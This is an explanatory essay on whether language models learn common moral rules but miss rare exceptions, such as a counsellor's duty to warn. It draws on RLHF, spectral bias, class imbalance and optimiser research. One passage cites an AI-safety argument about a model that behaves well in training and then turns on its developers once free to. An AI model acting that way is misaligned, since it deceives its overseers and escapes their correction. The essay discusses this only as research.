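# Do AI models learn common moral rules but miss the rare exceptions?

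## The question and the background it needs

Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models, which are programs that learn to continue text. Their developers then train them further to give answers people approve of. During training, the models pick up moral habits. They tend to tell the truth, refuse to help with violence, and protect private information. Nearly all such habits have exceptions, situations in which the usual rule gives the wrong answer. The training examples usually contain far fewer exceptions than cases where the rule holds, so the models may learn the rule well and the exceptions badly or not at all.

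An assistant should keep confidences, except when someone's life is in danger. This rule can serve as the example for the whole discussion. Suppose a counsellor is using an assistant to write up her case notes. A client has told her that he means to kill his former wife on Saturday, and she asks for wording that keeps this between her and the client. The right answer in almost every other conversation about case notes protects the client's confidentiality, but here the assistant ought to say that confidentiality gives way, and that the counsellor may be free or even obliged to warn the woman and the police.

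This exception is an ordinary one. *ContextAdapt* (Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi, 2026) tabulates professional norms from 24 codes and regulatory documents. The duty of confidentiality gives way in medicine to an identifiable, foreseeable risk of serious harm to the patient or a third party, and in law to the need to prevent reasonably certain death or substantial bodily harm. *Blind Refusal* (2026), a study of models that refuse to help people get round unjust rules, rejects a vignette much like the counsellor's because duty-to-warn provisions in most jurisdictions already cover it, so no rule needs breaking.

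AI companies have put both the confidentiality rule and its exception into the documents that set out how their models should behave. In its Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) wants the assistant to treat content as confidential unless it is marked as shareable, and also to try to prevent imminent real-world harm. Under *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's equivalent, the model should refer users to emergency services whenever a life is at risk, even if the business deploying it has instructed otherwise. Neither passage calls for the model to act alone. In one of OpenAI's examples, the assistant oversteps by announcing that it is contacting the police about a stranger hanging around outside a user's home. The exception here therefore concerns the advice the model gives the counsellor.

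### How a model comes to have values

Training starts with text prediction. The model learns to predict what comes next in an enormous quantity of writing, including medical codes, court cases and crime novels. Everything after that stage is post-training. It often begins with demonstrations, in which people write good answers to sample prompts and the model learns to imitate them. Next, developers collect preference data, which are pairs of answers to the same prompt with a label showing which one a rater preferred. They use these pairs to train a reward model, a network that scores answers, to give the preferred answers higher scores. Finally, in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the assistant produces answers, the reward model scores them, and training shifts the assistant toward answers that score well. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) describe this sequence formally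 in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* and note that developers run it repeatedly.

A model can learn the rule about confidences without anyone writing down the rule or its exception. Some developers do write such things down (Anthropic uses *Claude's Constitution* in training), but when Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) reviewed 94 papers on aligning AI with human values for *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, they found that most never define values and use preferences as a stand-in. With that approach, the exception enters the training data only if some passage, demonstration or comparison happens to contain it.

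Suppose a situation appears in 1 of every 10,000 preference pairs. It may be more or less common in real use. Casper and colleagues say developers should ideally collect feedback on examples similar to real use, with extra weight on those that are difficult for the reward model, but that in practice the conversations are not guaranteed to match any particular distribution well. A situation that one user in 10,000 brings up could therefore appear in one pair in a hundred, or in none. Smart and colleagues also describe researchers replacing human annotators with synthetic data and AI judges, so how rare a situation is in the data is partly the researchers' choice.

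Developers build the reward model on a pretrained language model, and *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) presents evidence that reward models' scores carry over value biases from the pretrained models. So a reward model might still pick up an exception from the pretraining text even if the preference pairs don't include it.

### Frequency and stakes

"Stakes" here means how much harm follows from mishandling a situation, regardless of how often it comes up. If a model always keeps confidences, and 1 in 10,000 test cases is an exception where it should break one, the model scores 99.99 per cent. Yet its exception recall, the share of true exceptions that it handles as exceptions, is zero. The average score hides this failure because every case has equal weight, however much harm a mistake would cause.

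But errors in the other direction add up quickly. A model that wrongly breaks confidence in 0.1 per cent of ordinary cases makes about ten needless disclosures for each justified warning. Whether that is acceptable depends on how bad a needless disclosure is compared with a death, which can't be determined from frequencies.

OpenAI's work on safety summaries illustrates the measurement side of the problem. The summaries are meant to help ChatGPT pick up on what OpenAI calls "rare but important moments" in otherwise ordinary conversations. In internal tests on everyday chats, OpenAI found no meaningful user preference between answers with the summaries and answers without them. A developer who looked only at average preference would have had no reason to keep the summaries.

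People misjudge such cases too. In a letter to the Canadian government, O'Leary (2026), a vice president at OpenAI, explained that in June 2025 an automated system had flagged the ChatGPT account of the person who later carried out the Tumbler Ridge attack. The company reviewed and banned the account but did not refer it to the police, because it saw no credible and imminent planning. OpenAI has since made its criteria more flexible and would refer the account under the new ones. The case is a real example of the confidentiality exception, in which the threshold for referral was too high by the company's own later standard. The decision was the company's, so it is not evidence of what a model had learned.

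A model can also disclose simply because the stakes are high, which complicates testing. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi wrote low-stakes and high-stakes versions of the same scenarios, without changing whether a professional may disclose. On medical confidentiality, where the right answer was to keep the information private in both versions, 10 of their 12 models did worse when the stakes were high. The score of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, fell from 92.5 per cent to 30 per cent. Such a model might pass a test of the counsellor's case even if it had learned only to disclose when a situation sounds serious.

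### Three different tails

The tail is the many kinds of case that each occur rarely, and the head is the frequent kinds. People use "tail" to mean at least three different things, which causes confusion when evidence about one is treated as evidence about another.

The counsellor's prompt describes a rare situation. Nearly all raters would presumably want the woman warned, but they hardly ever see a case like it.

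A minority view differs from a rare exception because the raters see the prompt and disagree about it. Suppose a patient with a reportable infectious disease will not consent to the report that the law requires. The *LingSante MedGuard Technical Report* (2026), on a model that screens medical answers, labels advice to wait for consent as unsafe. But according to Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi's table, the American Nurses Association holds that protecting confidentiality can be ethically justified even against a state reporting mandate. A rater who sides with the association is disagreeing with the label, not overlooking an exception. Adding more prompts of this kind would not preserve that view either, because the majority of raters would outvote it each time.

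Answers can also be unusual, meaning that they are unlikely outputs to an ordinary prompt. If someone asks an assistant a hundred times for help with routine case notes, most replies will look alike, but a few may propose something odd, such as leaving the session out of the notes altogether. Mode collapse happens when training concentrates the answers on a few typical ones.

One of these can easily occur without the others. A model that tells the counsellor to warn the woman every time it is asked has lost its variety but kept the exception, while a model that words its reply differently each time might still always advise keeping the secret. A model with good steerability, meaning that it can follow a stated perspective other than its default, might argue the nurses' position on request and still miss the threat in the notes, where nobody has stated any perspective. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*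 (2026) is about the loss of steerability across diverse perspectives, so it bears on minority views. It would bear on the counsellor's case only if someone showed that models that lose steerability also tend to lose the exceptions.

### Four ways to lose an exception

Suppose the assistant helps the counsellor hush the threat up. That one answer fits four different histories, and each would need a different repair.

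The exception may be missing from the training data. Researchers can check by searching the data from each training stage for cases, however worded, in which a threat of harm justifies breaking a confidence. If the preference pairs contain no such cases, and adding a batch of them fixes the failure, their absence was the cause. The exception seems unlikely to be missing from every stage, since many public statutes and professional codes state it. It is more plausible that it is missing only from post-training.

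The exception may instead be present in the training data but not learned. In that case, the search finds the pairs, but the reward model scores the wrong answer higher, or the assistant gets it wrong even when asked directly whether a counsellor may warn a person under threat. One possible reason is spectral bias, the tendency of neural networks to fit slowly varying parts of a function before rapidly varying ones. If the model succeeds on the training pairs but fails on rewordings of them, it has memorised the examples without learning the principle. The *LingSante MedGuard Technical Report* gives a possible example, in which the base model passed the advice to hold back the disease report as safe, with "no apparent compliance issue". That output alone cannot show whether the reporting duty was missing from the model's data or present but not learned. A single wrong answer is also weak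 evidence that nothing was learned. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026) cites work in which pretrained models, given enough attempts, match or beat their post-trained versions, so a fair test needs many samples.

A third possibility is that the model recognises the exception but does not act on it, so its answer names the problem and then goes ahead. *TenetBench* (Anichkov, Vinogradov and colleagues, 2026) measured something close to this by giving fourteen combinations of model and reasoning mode requests that conflict with clauses of Russian professional codes. Of the 551 answers that included a warning but no refusal, 400 still produced the offending text. Letting a model reason first did not reliably help. Two Qwen models refused about half as often with reasoning switched on. Of the 44 tasks they stopped refusing, they violated the clause while giving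 a warning in 21 and kept within it in 19.

Models seem to recognize a fairly broad range of moral considerations. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) found that models capture most of the considerations a person identifies in a case, and in a subset of 100 cases they raised more than twice as many that the person had not. Considerations that only the humans raised were more common among general duties and consequences specific to the case, such as a killing planned for Saturday.

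The *TenetBench* results give another reason for worry. Models conformed most often to clauses that protect confidential information (61 per cent of the time, against 28 per cent elsewhere), which Anichkov and colleagues attribute to general safety training on privacy. The eleven weaker combinations also conformed to prohibitions twice as often as to obligations (28.7 per cent against 14.3). A duty to warn is an obligation, and it can conflict with privacy. The counsellor's case therefore combines a rule of the kind that models follow best with an exception that resembles the kind that weaker models follow worst. Anichkov and colleagues did not test this exception, so it is a guess that models would miss it.

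Last, a later stage of training may have overwritten an exception the model had learned. Showing this requires saving a copy of the model after each stage and testing every copy on the same cases. If the copy from before RLHF answers that the counsellor should warn and the copy from after it does not, the model lost the exception during RLHF. Outsiders can rarely run this test on a commercial model because they seldom get the intermediate copies.

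### A version of the claim that could be false

"Models miss rare exceptions" is too loose to test, because rare cases may also be harder ones, or graver. The version to test is that at equal stakes and equal difficulty, error rises as the frequency of a moral constraint falls. Write E(f, s, d) for the error rate on a constraint that appears in training with frequency f, at stakes s and difficulty d. The hypothesis is then

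E(f₁, s, d) > E(f₂, s, d) whenever f₁ < f₂.

If the curve is flat, rarity doesn't explain the misses and the hypothesis is false. The test needs a measure of difficulty that doesn't depend on frequency. One option is to train models on equal numbers of examples of each constraint, treat two constraints as equally difficult if models get them wrong equally often, and only then make one of them rare. The number of examples matters as well as their share of the data, since 1 in 10,000 means ten examples in 100,000 pairs but a thousand in ten million. If the curve levelled off after a few dozen examples, rarity would be a minor problem in a large dataset.

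Real figures show how easily the comparison goes wrong. OpenAI estimates that 0.01 per cent of ChatGPT messages show signs of psychosis or mania and 0.05 per cent show signs of possible suicide planning, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed*. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes an update made with the help of more than 170 mental health experts. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* reports that responses to psychosis-related prompts followed the company's rules 27 per cent of the time before the update and 92 per cent after it. For suicide-related prompts, the figure rose from 77 to 91 per cent.

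The model did handle the rarer problem much worse at first, as the hypothesis predicts. But these are only two data points, and a delusion stated as fact may be harder to spot than a stated wish to die. The frequencies also describe what users send, not what the model trained on. The gap disappeared after the update, though users were presumably still sending much the same mix of messages. If frequency is the cause, it must be frequency in training, which a developer can change.

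The published results on exceptions like the counsellor's seem to count against the hypothesis. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi tested their 12 models on 107 scenarios, 24 of them built around exceptions to confidentiality, honesty or autonomy. The models stuck to the default where an exception applied in 3.5 per cent of the relevant responses, and wrongly invoked an exception in 1.3 per cent. They scored 2.5 points lower on exception scenarios than on ordinary ones, but this gap depended heavily on the choice of scenarios. Dropping a single template could widen it to 5.7 points or turn it into a 1.2-point lead for the exception scenarios.

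Models that could not recognize exceptions would not score like this. But the scenarios tend to state the decisive facts outright, and the exceptions come from published professional codes, which a web-scale training set probably contains many copies of. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi did not measure how often each exception occurs in training, so their result is strong evidence that models can handle well-documented exceptions but weak evidence about how they handle exceptions that are rare in training.

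## Why networks fit broad patterns first

Networks trained by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a network's weights to reduce its error, tend to learn slowly varying patterns before rapidly varying ones. This tendency is called spectral bias. A rule such as keeping confidences gives the same answer across a huge range of conversations, while an exception changes the answer in a narrow set of them. If exceptions therefore count as rapidly varying patterns, networks should learn them late.

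### How the error shrinks

A simple example is a network with one input, a position on a circle, and one output that is trained to match a target curve. Any such curve is a sum of waves. A wave of frequency k rises and falls k times on one trip round the circle, so a low k means slow variation. The network's error (its output minus the target) is also a curve, so it is also a sum of waves.

In each step of gradient descent, every training example pushes the weights toward reducing its own error. The examples share the weights, so a push from one also moves the output at others, mostly at inputs close to it. A matrix H records these side effects: the entry H_ij is how far a push from example j moves the output at example i. If r is the list of errors and η is the learning rate, meaning the size of a step, then

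r(t+1) = r(t) − ηH r(t).

Some patterns of error, the eigenvectors of H, keep their shape under this step and only shrink. Each has its own eigenvalue λ_i, which sets how fast. After t steps, the error in component i is

r_i(t) = (1 − ηλ_i)^t r_i(0) ≈ exp(−ηλ_i t) r_i(0).

*The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies* (Basri, Jacobs and colleagues, 2019) calculates the eigenvalues for a two-layer network with evenly spread data. When the data lie on a circle, the eigenvectors are the waves, and the eigenvalue λ for a wave of frequency k falls roughly as 1/k², so the time needed to learn that wave grows as k². The derivation treats H as constant, which is a good approximation only for very wide networks whose weights hardly change during training.

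Rapidly varying waves have small eigenvalues because the updates from neighbouring examples mostly cancel. When the error varies rapidly, one example moves the output up and the next moves it down. When it varies slowly, neighbouring examples all move the output in the same direction, so their updates add up.

Suppose the target is the sum of two equally tall waves, with k = 1 and k = 10. By the 1/k² rule, the second has an eigenvalue a hundred times smaller, so let ηλ be 0.1 for the first and 0.001 for the second. After 50 steps, less than 1 per cent of the error in the k = 1 wave remains, but 95 per cent of the error in the k = 10 wave does. The network's output therefore looks almost like the k = 1 wave alone. The k = 10 wave takes about 5,000 steps to become as accurate as the k = 1 wave was after 50.

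An exception is more like a bump than a ripple. Suppose the target is 0 everywhere except on 1 per cent of the circle, where it jumps to 1. This bump is a sum of many waves, and those up to k = 10 supply only about a fifth of its height, spread over a stretch several times too wide. Partway through training, when the network has learned only those waves, it has a weak version of the exception in roughly the right area. An assistant in that state would lean slightly toward disclosure in many conversations similar to the counsellor's, but not nearly far enough in hers.

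### Sine waves and photographs

The name comes from *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, in which Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2019) trained a six-layer network on a sum of ten sine waves with frequencies from 5 to 50. The network fitted the low frequencies first, even when the highest-frequency wave was ten times as tall as the lowest-frequency one and so missing it added far more to the training error. They also shifted all the weights of trained networks slightly in random directions, which damaged the high frequencies much more than the low ones. This matters for exceptions that a later stage of training might overwrite, although further training is not a random shift.

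The k² prediction held up well in simple cases. Basri and colleagues timed how long networks took to get within 5 per cent of a single wave and found that the time grew as k to a power between 1.94 and 2.15, in both deep and shallow networks. The prediction was a poor guide to their example with two waves, k = 4 and k = 14. The network fitted the slower wave after 50 passes through the data and the whole curve after about 22,000, roughly 440 times as long. The k² rule alone would give a ratio of about 12, though fitting the whole curve may also be a stricter milestone.

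Splitting a classifier's output into waves directly is impractical for photographs, because they have thousands of pixel values. Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs (2021), in *Spectral Bias in Practice*, instead added wave-shaped noise to the training labels and tracked when the classifier began to reproduce it. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, networks learned low-frequency noise almost immediately, but never learned noise of high enough frequency in 250 passes through the training data.

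They then blended pairs of photographs step by step and tracked the classifier's output. As training went on, the output varied less between two pictures of the same class and more between pictures of different classes. This difference in variation was larger in more accurate classifiers. So a well-trained network's output is flat where the answer stays the same and steep where it changes. To fit an exception, a network needs that steepness at the exception's edge.

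### Two meanings of "frequency"

Spectral bias is the tendency of networks to learn low frequencies first, where "frequency" means how quickly the right answer changes as the input changes. In the hypothesis about exceptions, "frequency" instead means how often a case occurs in training. The claim that networks learn low frequencies first is therefore different from the claim that they learn common cases first, though the two are easily confused.

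The right answer can vary rapidly among common requests and slowly among rare ones. Users often ask for help posting a picture of a friend, and the right answer can flip when "she said I can" becomes "she said I can't". Requests for help making a nerve agent are rare, but nearly all similar requests call for the same refusal.

*Frequency Bias in Neural Networks for Input of Non-Uniform Density* (Basri, Galun and colleagues, 2020) combines frequency and data density in one formula. For data on a circle, the time a network takes to learn a wave of frequency κ grows as κ²/p, where p is the density of the data in that region. If one region has 50 times as many examples as another and its pattern varies five times as fast, the network learns that pattern in half the time (25/50 compared with 1/1). In the paper's illustration, the network needed 40 passes to fit a slow wave where data was sparse.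 By then it had fitted most of a fast wave where data was dense.

An exception like the counsellor's could therefore be slow to learn because it is rare, because it is sharp, or both. The hypothesis is only about rarity. Sharpness is a kind of difficulty, which a fair test has to hold fixed.

### What replaces waves in text

Text inputs don't lie on a circle, so researchers need another measure of how fast a function varies. Belis, Bowles and colleagues (2026) explain in *Spectral methods* that, for strings of bits, the counterpart of a high-frequency wave is the parity of many bits, meaning whether the number of ones among them is even. Flipping any one of those bits changes the parity. A function's sensitivity at an input is the number of single-bit flips that change its output, and its average sensitivity is the mean over all inputs.

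*Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues, 2022) tracked this measure in transformers, the type of network behind nearly all current language models. The transformers' functions became more sensitive as training went on, both on artificial bit strings and on film reviews labelled positive or negative. This is the closest match in text to spectral bias. The same transformers also learned, almost perfectly, rules that depend on only a few input bits, even though 10 per cent of the training labels were wrong.

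A second line of work looks at which statistical patterns in the data models learn first. *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers* (2024) found that transformers trained on natural language learn how small groups of words go together before they learn how larger groups do. *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* (2025) found a similar order in grammar. Models learn to make verbs agree with their subjects in separate jumps, each roughly covering a longer distance between the two words. In the counsellor's notes, the threat might come several paragraphs before her request. A model would presumably learn that "confidential" tends to go with "client" long before it learned that a sentence so far back changes what it should advise.

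Some of these early tendencies persist. According to *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025), models continue to over-predict words that are common overall, even as they get better at using the words immediately before the one being predicted. Larger models rely less on these simple statistics than smaller ones.

*Position* (2026), which argues for studying how models change during training, separates this bias toward simple statistics from spectral bias. It also raises the possibility that networks just learn whatever occurs disproportionately often, which would undercut both explanations. Simple, slowly varying patterns may happen to occur most often in nature or in the data people collect. If so, some of the evidence for spectral bias in natural data is evidence about rarity instead. Experiments that control how quickly a pattern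 varies separately from how often it occurs are more informative, but *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that researchers seldom manipulate training data at realistic scale because of the cost.

### Rules before exceptions

Children learning English often say "went" at first, then "goed", and later "went" again. Sabatelli (2026), in *The Dynamics of Quasiregular Neural Learning*, looked for the same sequence in a small network. The rule was a sine wave, and the exception was a short stretch of inputs where the correct value lay 0.8 above the wave. In that stretch, an output on the wave means the network is following the rule, while an output 0.8 above it is correct.

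When exceptions made up about 15 per cent of the data, the network's score on them first rose to about 0.65, then fell to 0.43, and finally approached 0.8. Its error on the regular cases kept falling during that drop, so measuring only those cases would not have revealed it.

Sabatelli then varied how often the exceptions appeared but kept their position and size fixed. At 2.5 per cent, or about six examples out of 256, the network still got more than halfway to the exception early on. It then fell back by about 0.5, most of the way to the rule, before recovering. At 40 per cent, there was almost no relapse. This is a small version of the test the hypothesis needs, because only rarity varies. Rarity made the error much worse in the middle of training, but the network recovered by the end.

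The relapse also depends on the rule. With one of the four rules Sabatelli tried, the network learned the exception with almost no relapse. These networks were trained on the same few examples up to 1,200 times, whereas a large language model may be trained on a given passage only once or a few times, so its full recovery is far from guaranteed.

Language models trained on artificial or narrow tasks show related effects. *Developmental approach reveals the statistical learning of Neural Language Models* (2026) describes a model that, partway through training, rated some word sequences it had never seen as more likely than some it had seen. The mistakes stayed within the right grammatical category, as "goed" does when used for "went".

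*Not All Irregularity Is Equal* (2026) shows that an exception can still cause errors after training. The task was to form the past tense of Japanese verbs. One irregular type made up less than 1 per cent of the data but caused 30 to 43 per cent of the remaining errors, which high overall accuracy concealed. Removing that type from the data improved the models more than removing all the irregular verbs did, so irregularity alone can't explain the errors. The paper attributes them to this type being easy to confuse with others, but the experiment does not separate the effect of that confusion from the effect of the type's rarity.

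Exceptions in the training data can also make a model less accurate on the rule. In *Tolerance Principle and Small Language Model Learning*, Friedman, Harnad and Shi (2026) trained small models on made-up sentences that mostly followed one word-order rule, varying the share that broke it. They were testing a theory of child language in which a rule survives up to a fixed number of exceptions and then collapses. The models' accuracy on the rule declined gradually as the share of exceptions rose, with no significant drop at the predicted threshold. A developer who adds exceptions to the training data should therefore expect some loss of accuracy on the rule, probably a gradual one.

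### Is a moral exception an abrupt change?

Changing one word in the counsellor's notes, so that the client plans to call his former wife on Saturday instead of kill her, reverses the right advice. The right advice can therefore change abruptly even when the wording barely changes.

But the wording is only the input to the first layer. By the middle of a trained language model, the prompts with "kill" and "call" probably have quite different representations, because distinguishing them helps the model predict text. Whatever the model learns next builds on those representations. Rahaman and colleagues showed that the arrangement of inputs affects how easily a network learns, using inputs that lay along a flower-shaped curve in a plane. The more petals the flower had, the more easily the network learned a target that varied rapidly along the curve. With many petals, points that are close together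 along the curve can lie well apart in the plane, so a function that varies more smoothly across the plane can fit the target.

A reward model starts from a pretrained model, which may already separate "nobody is in danger" from "somebody is in danger". If so, the reward model could get the exception right with a score that changes gradually between the two. One could check this by comparing the distance between the model's representations of the two versions of the notes with the distance between its representations of two harmless rewordings. Exceptions that depend on something the pretrained model barely represents, such as an obscure point of local law, would still require an abrupt change in score.

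Spectral bias is also used in a more hopeful argument about AI safety, against the worry that a model could behave well throughout training and then turn on its developers once it is free to. The argument is that such a switch would be an abrupt change of behaviour, which is hard for networks to learn, so they are unlikely to learn it by default. If this is right, the same bias should also make it hard for a model to learn abrupt changes for the better, such as breaking a confidence to save someone.

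Theory gives the argument some support. *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (2024) shows that a transformer computing a highly sensitive function must sit at a very steep minimum of the error, where a small change in the weights ruins the fit. In *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026) proved that, for long enough inputs, almost every transformer with randomly chosen weights has many inputs for which flipping any one bit leaves the answer unchanged. Parity has no such inputs, because flipping any bit changes its answer, and the transformers they trained on it failed to learn it.

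The function FIRST, which copies the first bit, has no such inputs either. That one bit decides the answer, as "kill" does in the notes. The proof rules out learning FIRST for very long inputs, yet Kövér and colleagues' transformers learned it reliably at moderate lengths. In practice, then, functions are hard to learn when nearly every symbol can reverse the answer, not when a single symbol decides it.

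Moral exceptions are rarely like that. Suppose a model should advise disclosure only if there is a threat, it is serious, the victim is identifiable, and the danger is near. Treat each of these four facts as a bit. In 11 of the 16 combinations, no single change affects the answer, which easily satisfies Kövér and colleagues' condition. The average sensitivity is 0.5, compared with 1 for FIRST and 4 for the parity of four bits. By this measure the exception is a simple function, and adding more conditions makes it simpler.

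This is less reassuring than it sounds, because "Never disclose" is even simpler, with a sensitivity of zero, and is right in 15 of the 16 combinations. A network biased toward simple functions can easily settle on that wrong rule, and only the error on the sixteenth combination pushes it away.

Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026) show in *Trapped by simplicity* how that error signal can fail. They randomly flipped some of the input bits in the training data, kept the labels correct, and then tested transformers on clean inputs. The transformers learned parities of a few bits and some majority functions. They typically failed to learn randomly chosen functions of a few bits, even though they scored close to the best possible on noisy validation data. The function that predicts best from noisy inputs is often simpler than the true one, and the transformers learned the simpler function instead.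 In a case designed to produce this failure, adding a sensitivity-based term to the training objective prevented it.

A small calculation shows why this would affect rare exceptions. Say 1 per cent of conversations contain a real threat, and noise makes the sign of a threat appear or disappear in 5 per cent of all conversations. Then only about 16 per cent of the conversations that show the sign contain a real threat, and the most accurate policy is to ignore the sign. Death threats appear by accident far less often than that, so a model would probably still learn the exception in the counsellor's case. It may not learn an exception with a fainter sign, such as a hint that a user's "friend" is the user. More training on the same data would not help, because ignoring such a noisy sign gives the lowest error.

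### What is left when training stops

Without noise of that kind, the error in any component with λ_i above zero keeps shrinking toward zero, because exp(−ηλ_i t) goes to zero however small λ_i is. The theory therefore supports a claim about how fast and in what order the network learns the components. If training stops after T steps, the network has learned the components for which ηλ_i T is well above 1 and has barely started on those for which it is well below 1.

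The length of each training stage therefore matters. Pretraining is long enough for a model to learn an exception that many legal and medical texts spell out. That fits Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi's finding that models rarely stick to the default on well-documented professional exceptions. Post-training is usually much shorter, so it could end well before the model learns an exception that appears only in the preference data and that the pretrained model does not already represent.

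The strength of the bias depends on the network's design. In *On the Activation Function Dependence of the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, Hong, Siegel and colleagues (2022) compared activation functions, which each unit applies to its input. With the common ReLU function, which outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged, the gap between the largest and smallest eigenvalues grows rapidly with the network's width, but with a triangular "Hat" function it stays bounded. When they trained networks on a sum of three sine waves, the ReLU network learned the slow wave first, while the Hat network showed no such order.

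Smooth activation functions tend to strengthen the bias toward fitting broad patterns first, according to *Neural Spectral Bias and Conformal Correlators I* (2026). *Autocorrelation Reintroduces Spectral Bias in KANs for Time Series Forecasting* (2026) finds that inputs correlated over time bring the bias back in KANs, a newer type of network. Bhattamishra and colleagues found that transformers learn functions that are less sensitive to changes in the input than those learned by LSTMs, an older design for processing text, even when both fit the training data almost perfectly.

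The bias toward broad patterns is also not always strong enough to be useful. *Functional Regularization for Reinforcement Learning via Learned Fourier Features* (2021) starts from the same eigenvalues, which fall as the inverse square of the frequency, and describes this decline as rather slow. It argues that ordinary networks too often fit rapid variations that are only noise.

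## How rare examples are learned or missed

Spectral bias slows learning when the right answer changes sharply. Rarity also slows learning, even when the rare pattern is no sharper than the common ones, because each training step averages over many examples and a rare case contributes very little to the average.

### How much rarity slows training

Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, work out the effect in a deliberately oversimplified model. Each kind of case k has a single weight w_k of its own, and the correct value of every weight is 0. All the kinds are equally easy, since gradient descent could learn any one of them in a single step if it trained on nothing else. But it trains on the average loss, in which each kind counts in proportion to its frequency π_k. With step size α, the weight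 after t steps is

w_k(t) = (1 − απ_k)^t w_k(0).

With a step size α of 1, a kind of example that makes up a tenth of the data loses 90 per cent of its error in 22 steps, but one that makes up 1/10,000 of the data needs about 23,000. Bigger steps don't help much, because the weight for the most common kind overshoots on every step once α is above 1/π, where π is that kind's share of the data. If the most common kind is nearly all of the data, as ordinary requests about case notes would be, this limit on α is close to 1.

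In practice, each step uses a small batch of examples. With 64 in a batch, 23,000 steps cover about 1.5 million examples, of which about 147 are exceptions. If exceptions were half as common, training would take twice as many steps but still need about 147 of them. So in this model, for a given batch size and step size, how well the exception is learned depends on the number of exceptions seen, regardless of their share of the data. Ten exceptions would leave 86 per cent of the error, and a thousand would remove nearly all of it.

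Real networks are also slow to learn rare examples. Kunstner and colleagues trained GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model, on Wikipedia text and sorted the possible next tokens (words or pieces of words) by how common they were. With stochastic gradient descent, a basic training method, the model improved on common tokens but made little or no progress on the rarest.

Rare words might be harder to predict, so the researchers also made the classes in ordinary image tasks uneven in size. They took MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits with about 5,000 images in each of its ten classes, and added about 10,000 new classes of five images each. The new images were copies of old ones with a small barcode in the corner. Half of the data then belonged to rare classes, and plain gradient descent made almost no progress on that half.

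Reading a barcode may be harder than reading a digit, so this comparison doesn't quite hold difficulty fixed. Another of their experiments comes closer by training a simple linear classifier on random inputs unrelated to the labels, so that the classes differed only in frequency. Gradient descent again learned the rare classes more slowly, even when every step used the whole dataset, which rules out chance variation between batches as the cause.

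### Adam and Muon

Developers usually train language models with Adam rather than plain gradient descent. Adam is an optimiser (a rule for turning gradients into weight updates) that divides each weight's update by the typical size of that weight's recent gradients. In Kunstner and colleagues' experiments, models trained with Adam made good progress on both common and rare classes.

Sign descent, a simplified relative of Adam that uses only the sign of each gradient and not its size, shows why. In the model above, the gradient for a rare kind is small because it contains the factor π_k, and taking the sign removes that factor. The model then learns a kind with frequency 1/10,000 as fast as any other. Kunstner and colleagues also proved a version of this for a simple classifier. Under gradient descent, the loss on class k falls as 1/(π_k t), whereas under sign descent it falls exponentially,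 at a rate that doesn't depend on π_k.

This only works if the rare kind has weights of its own. Rare words do, because each possible next token has its own row of weights in the model's last layer. The counsellor's exception probably has few such weights. A reply advising the counsellor to warn the woman uses ordinary words, and many of the weights that produce it also produce replies that protect a confidence. For a shared weight, training adds the gradients from all the examples before Adam rescales the sum. If one exception pushes the weight up and 9,999 ordinary cases push it down, the weight goes down.

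The exception can still win later, once the network fits the ordinary cases so well that their gradients nearly vanish. It can also win earlier if some weights inside the network respond to threats and to little else. Kunstner and colleagues suggest that Adam could help with rare rules of this sort if intermediate layers capture them, but their experiments are about rare classes, and mostly about training loss. (On the GPT-2 model, loss on held-out text followed a similar pattern.)

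Muon, a newer optimiser, treats common and rare items more evenly than Adam does. It splits the update to each weight matrix into independent directions and gives them all the same strength, so the directions that carry common facts can't dominate those that carry rare ones. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning*. They trained a small language model to answer questions about the invented biographies of more than 200,000 people, some of whom appeared far more often than others. The model became nearly perfect on the most frequent people with plain gradient descent, Adam or Muon. On the rarest people, it did poorly with plain gradient descent, better with Adam, and substantially better again with Muon.

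Wang and colleagues also analysed a one-layer model. When the network represented different facts with separate coordinates, Adam learned them about as evenly as Muon did, but when the facts shared coordinates, Adam could learn them about as unevenly as plain gradient descent. Muon learned the facts evenly in both cases. For all three methods, the gap between the best-learned and worst-learned facts widened early in training, then narrowed as the model learned everything well. A developer who stops training early might therefore end up with a model whose gap is near its widest.

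The proof assumes that the representations of different facts are at right angles. This is reasonable for facts, since one stranger's birthday has no bearing on another's. Wang and colleagues checked the assumption on 3,000 facts in Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, and found average angles close to 90 degrees. But it fits moral exceptions poorly, because a prompt like the counsellor's closely resembles thousands of prompts that call for the opposite answer. Muon's advantage on rare facts may therefore be smaller or absent for moral exceptions.

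If error rises as frequency falls, how steeply it rises depends partly on the optimiser. Rarity appears to impair learning severely under plain gradient descent, but much less under the optimisers that developers actually use, at least for words and facts.

### Exceptions that appear once or never

No optimiser can help with a case that isn't in the data. If an exception has frequency 1/n and a developer draws n examples independently, the chance that none of them is the exception is

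(1 − 1/n)^n ≈ 1/e ≈ 37 per cent.

The chance that such an exception appears exactly once is also about 37 per cent, which leaves 26 per cent for two or more appearances. The tail contains many different exceptions, so out of a thousand that each have frequency 1/n, a developer should expect about 370 to be missing and another 370 to appear only once.

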